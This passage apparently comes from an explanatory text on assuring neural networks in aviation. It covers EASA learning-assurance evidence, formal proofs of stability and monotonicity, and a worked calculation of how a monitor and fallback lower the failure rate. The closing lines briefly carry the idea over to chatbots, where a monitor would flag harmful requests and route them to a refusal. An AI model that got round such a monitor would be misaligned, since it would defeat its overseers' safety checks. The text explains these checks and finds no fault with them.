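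Under the guidance, applicants provide separate evidence for most of the five premises. They define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They test how well the trained model generalises and how stable it is. They check the model again on the hardware that will run it, which addresses rounding. Where they can't explain or verify the network well enough, they have to limit the remaining risk by other means, such as a monitor and a fallback.

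*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (EASA and Collins Aerospace, 2023) examines where proofs fit into this process. Its example is a network that estimates a mechanical bearing's remaining life from sensor data. Useful properties include stability, meaning that a small sensor error changes the estimate only slightly, and monotonicity, meaning that signs of greater wear never lengthen the predicted life. Such proofs support some parts of the safety case, and tests have to support the others. A proof of monotonicity, for example, doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

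In the running example, the monitor sends 0.013% of inputs to the fallback. If the fallback fails on at most 1% of those, the whole system fails at most 1.3 times in a million uses, compared with 32 times for the network alone. By the rule of three, about 300 tests of the fallback without a failure, on inputs drawn from outside the square, support the 1% figure with 95% confidence. Showing the same overall rate by testing the complete system would take about 2.4 million such tests.

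This calculation relies on accurate sensors and on the 0.013% figure, which comes from an assumed input distribution. If the sensors exceed their stated error once in 10,000 uses, the upper bound on the failure probability rises to about 101 in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the sensors, so a better proof about the network would hardly lower the bound.

In a chatbot, the obvious fallback for this approach would be to refuse the request. The monitor would be harder to build, because it has to recognise harmful requests and there is no exact specification of which requests are harmful.
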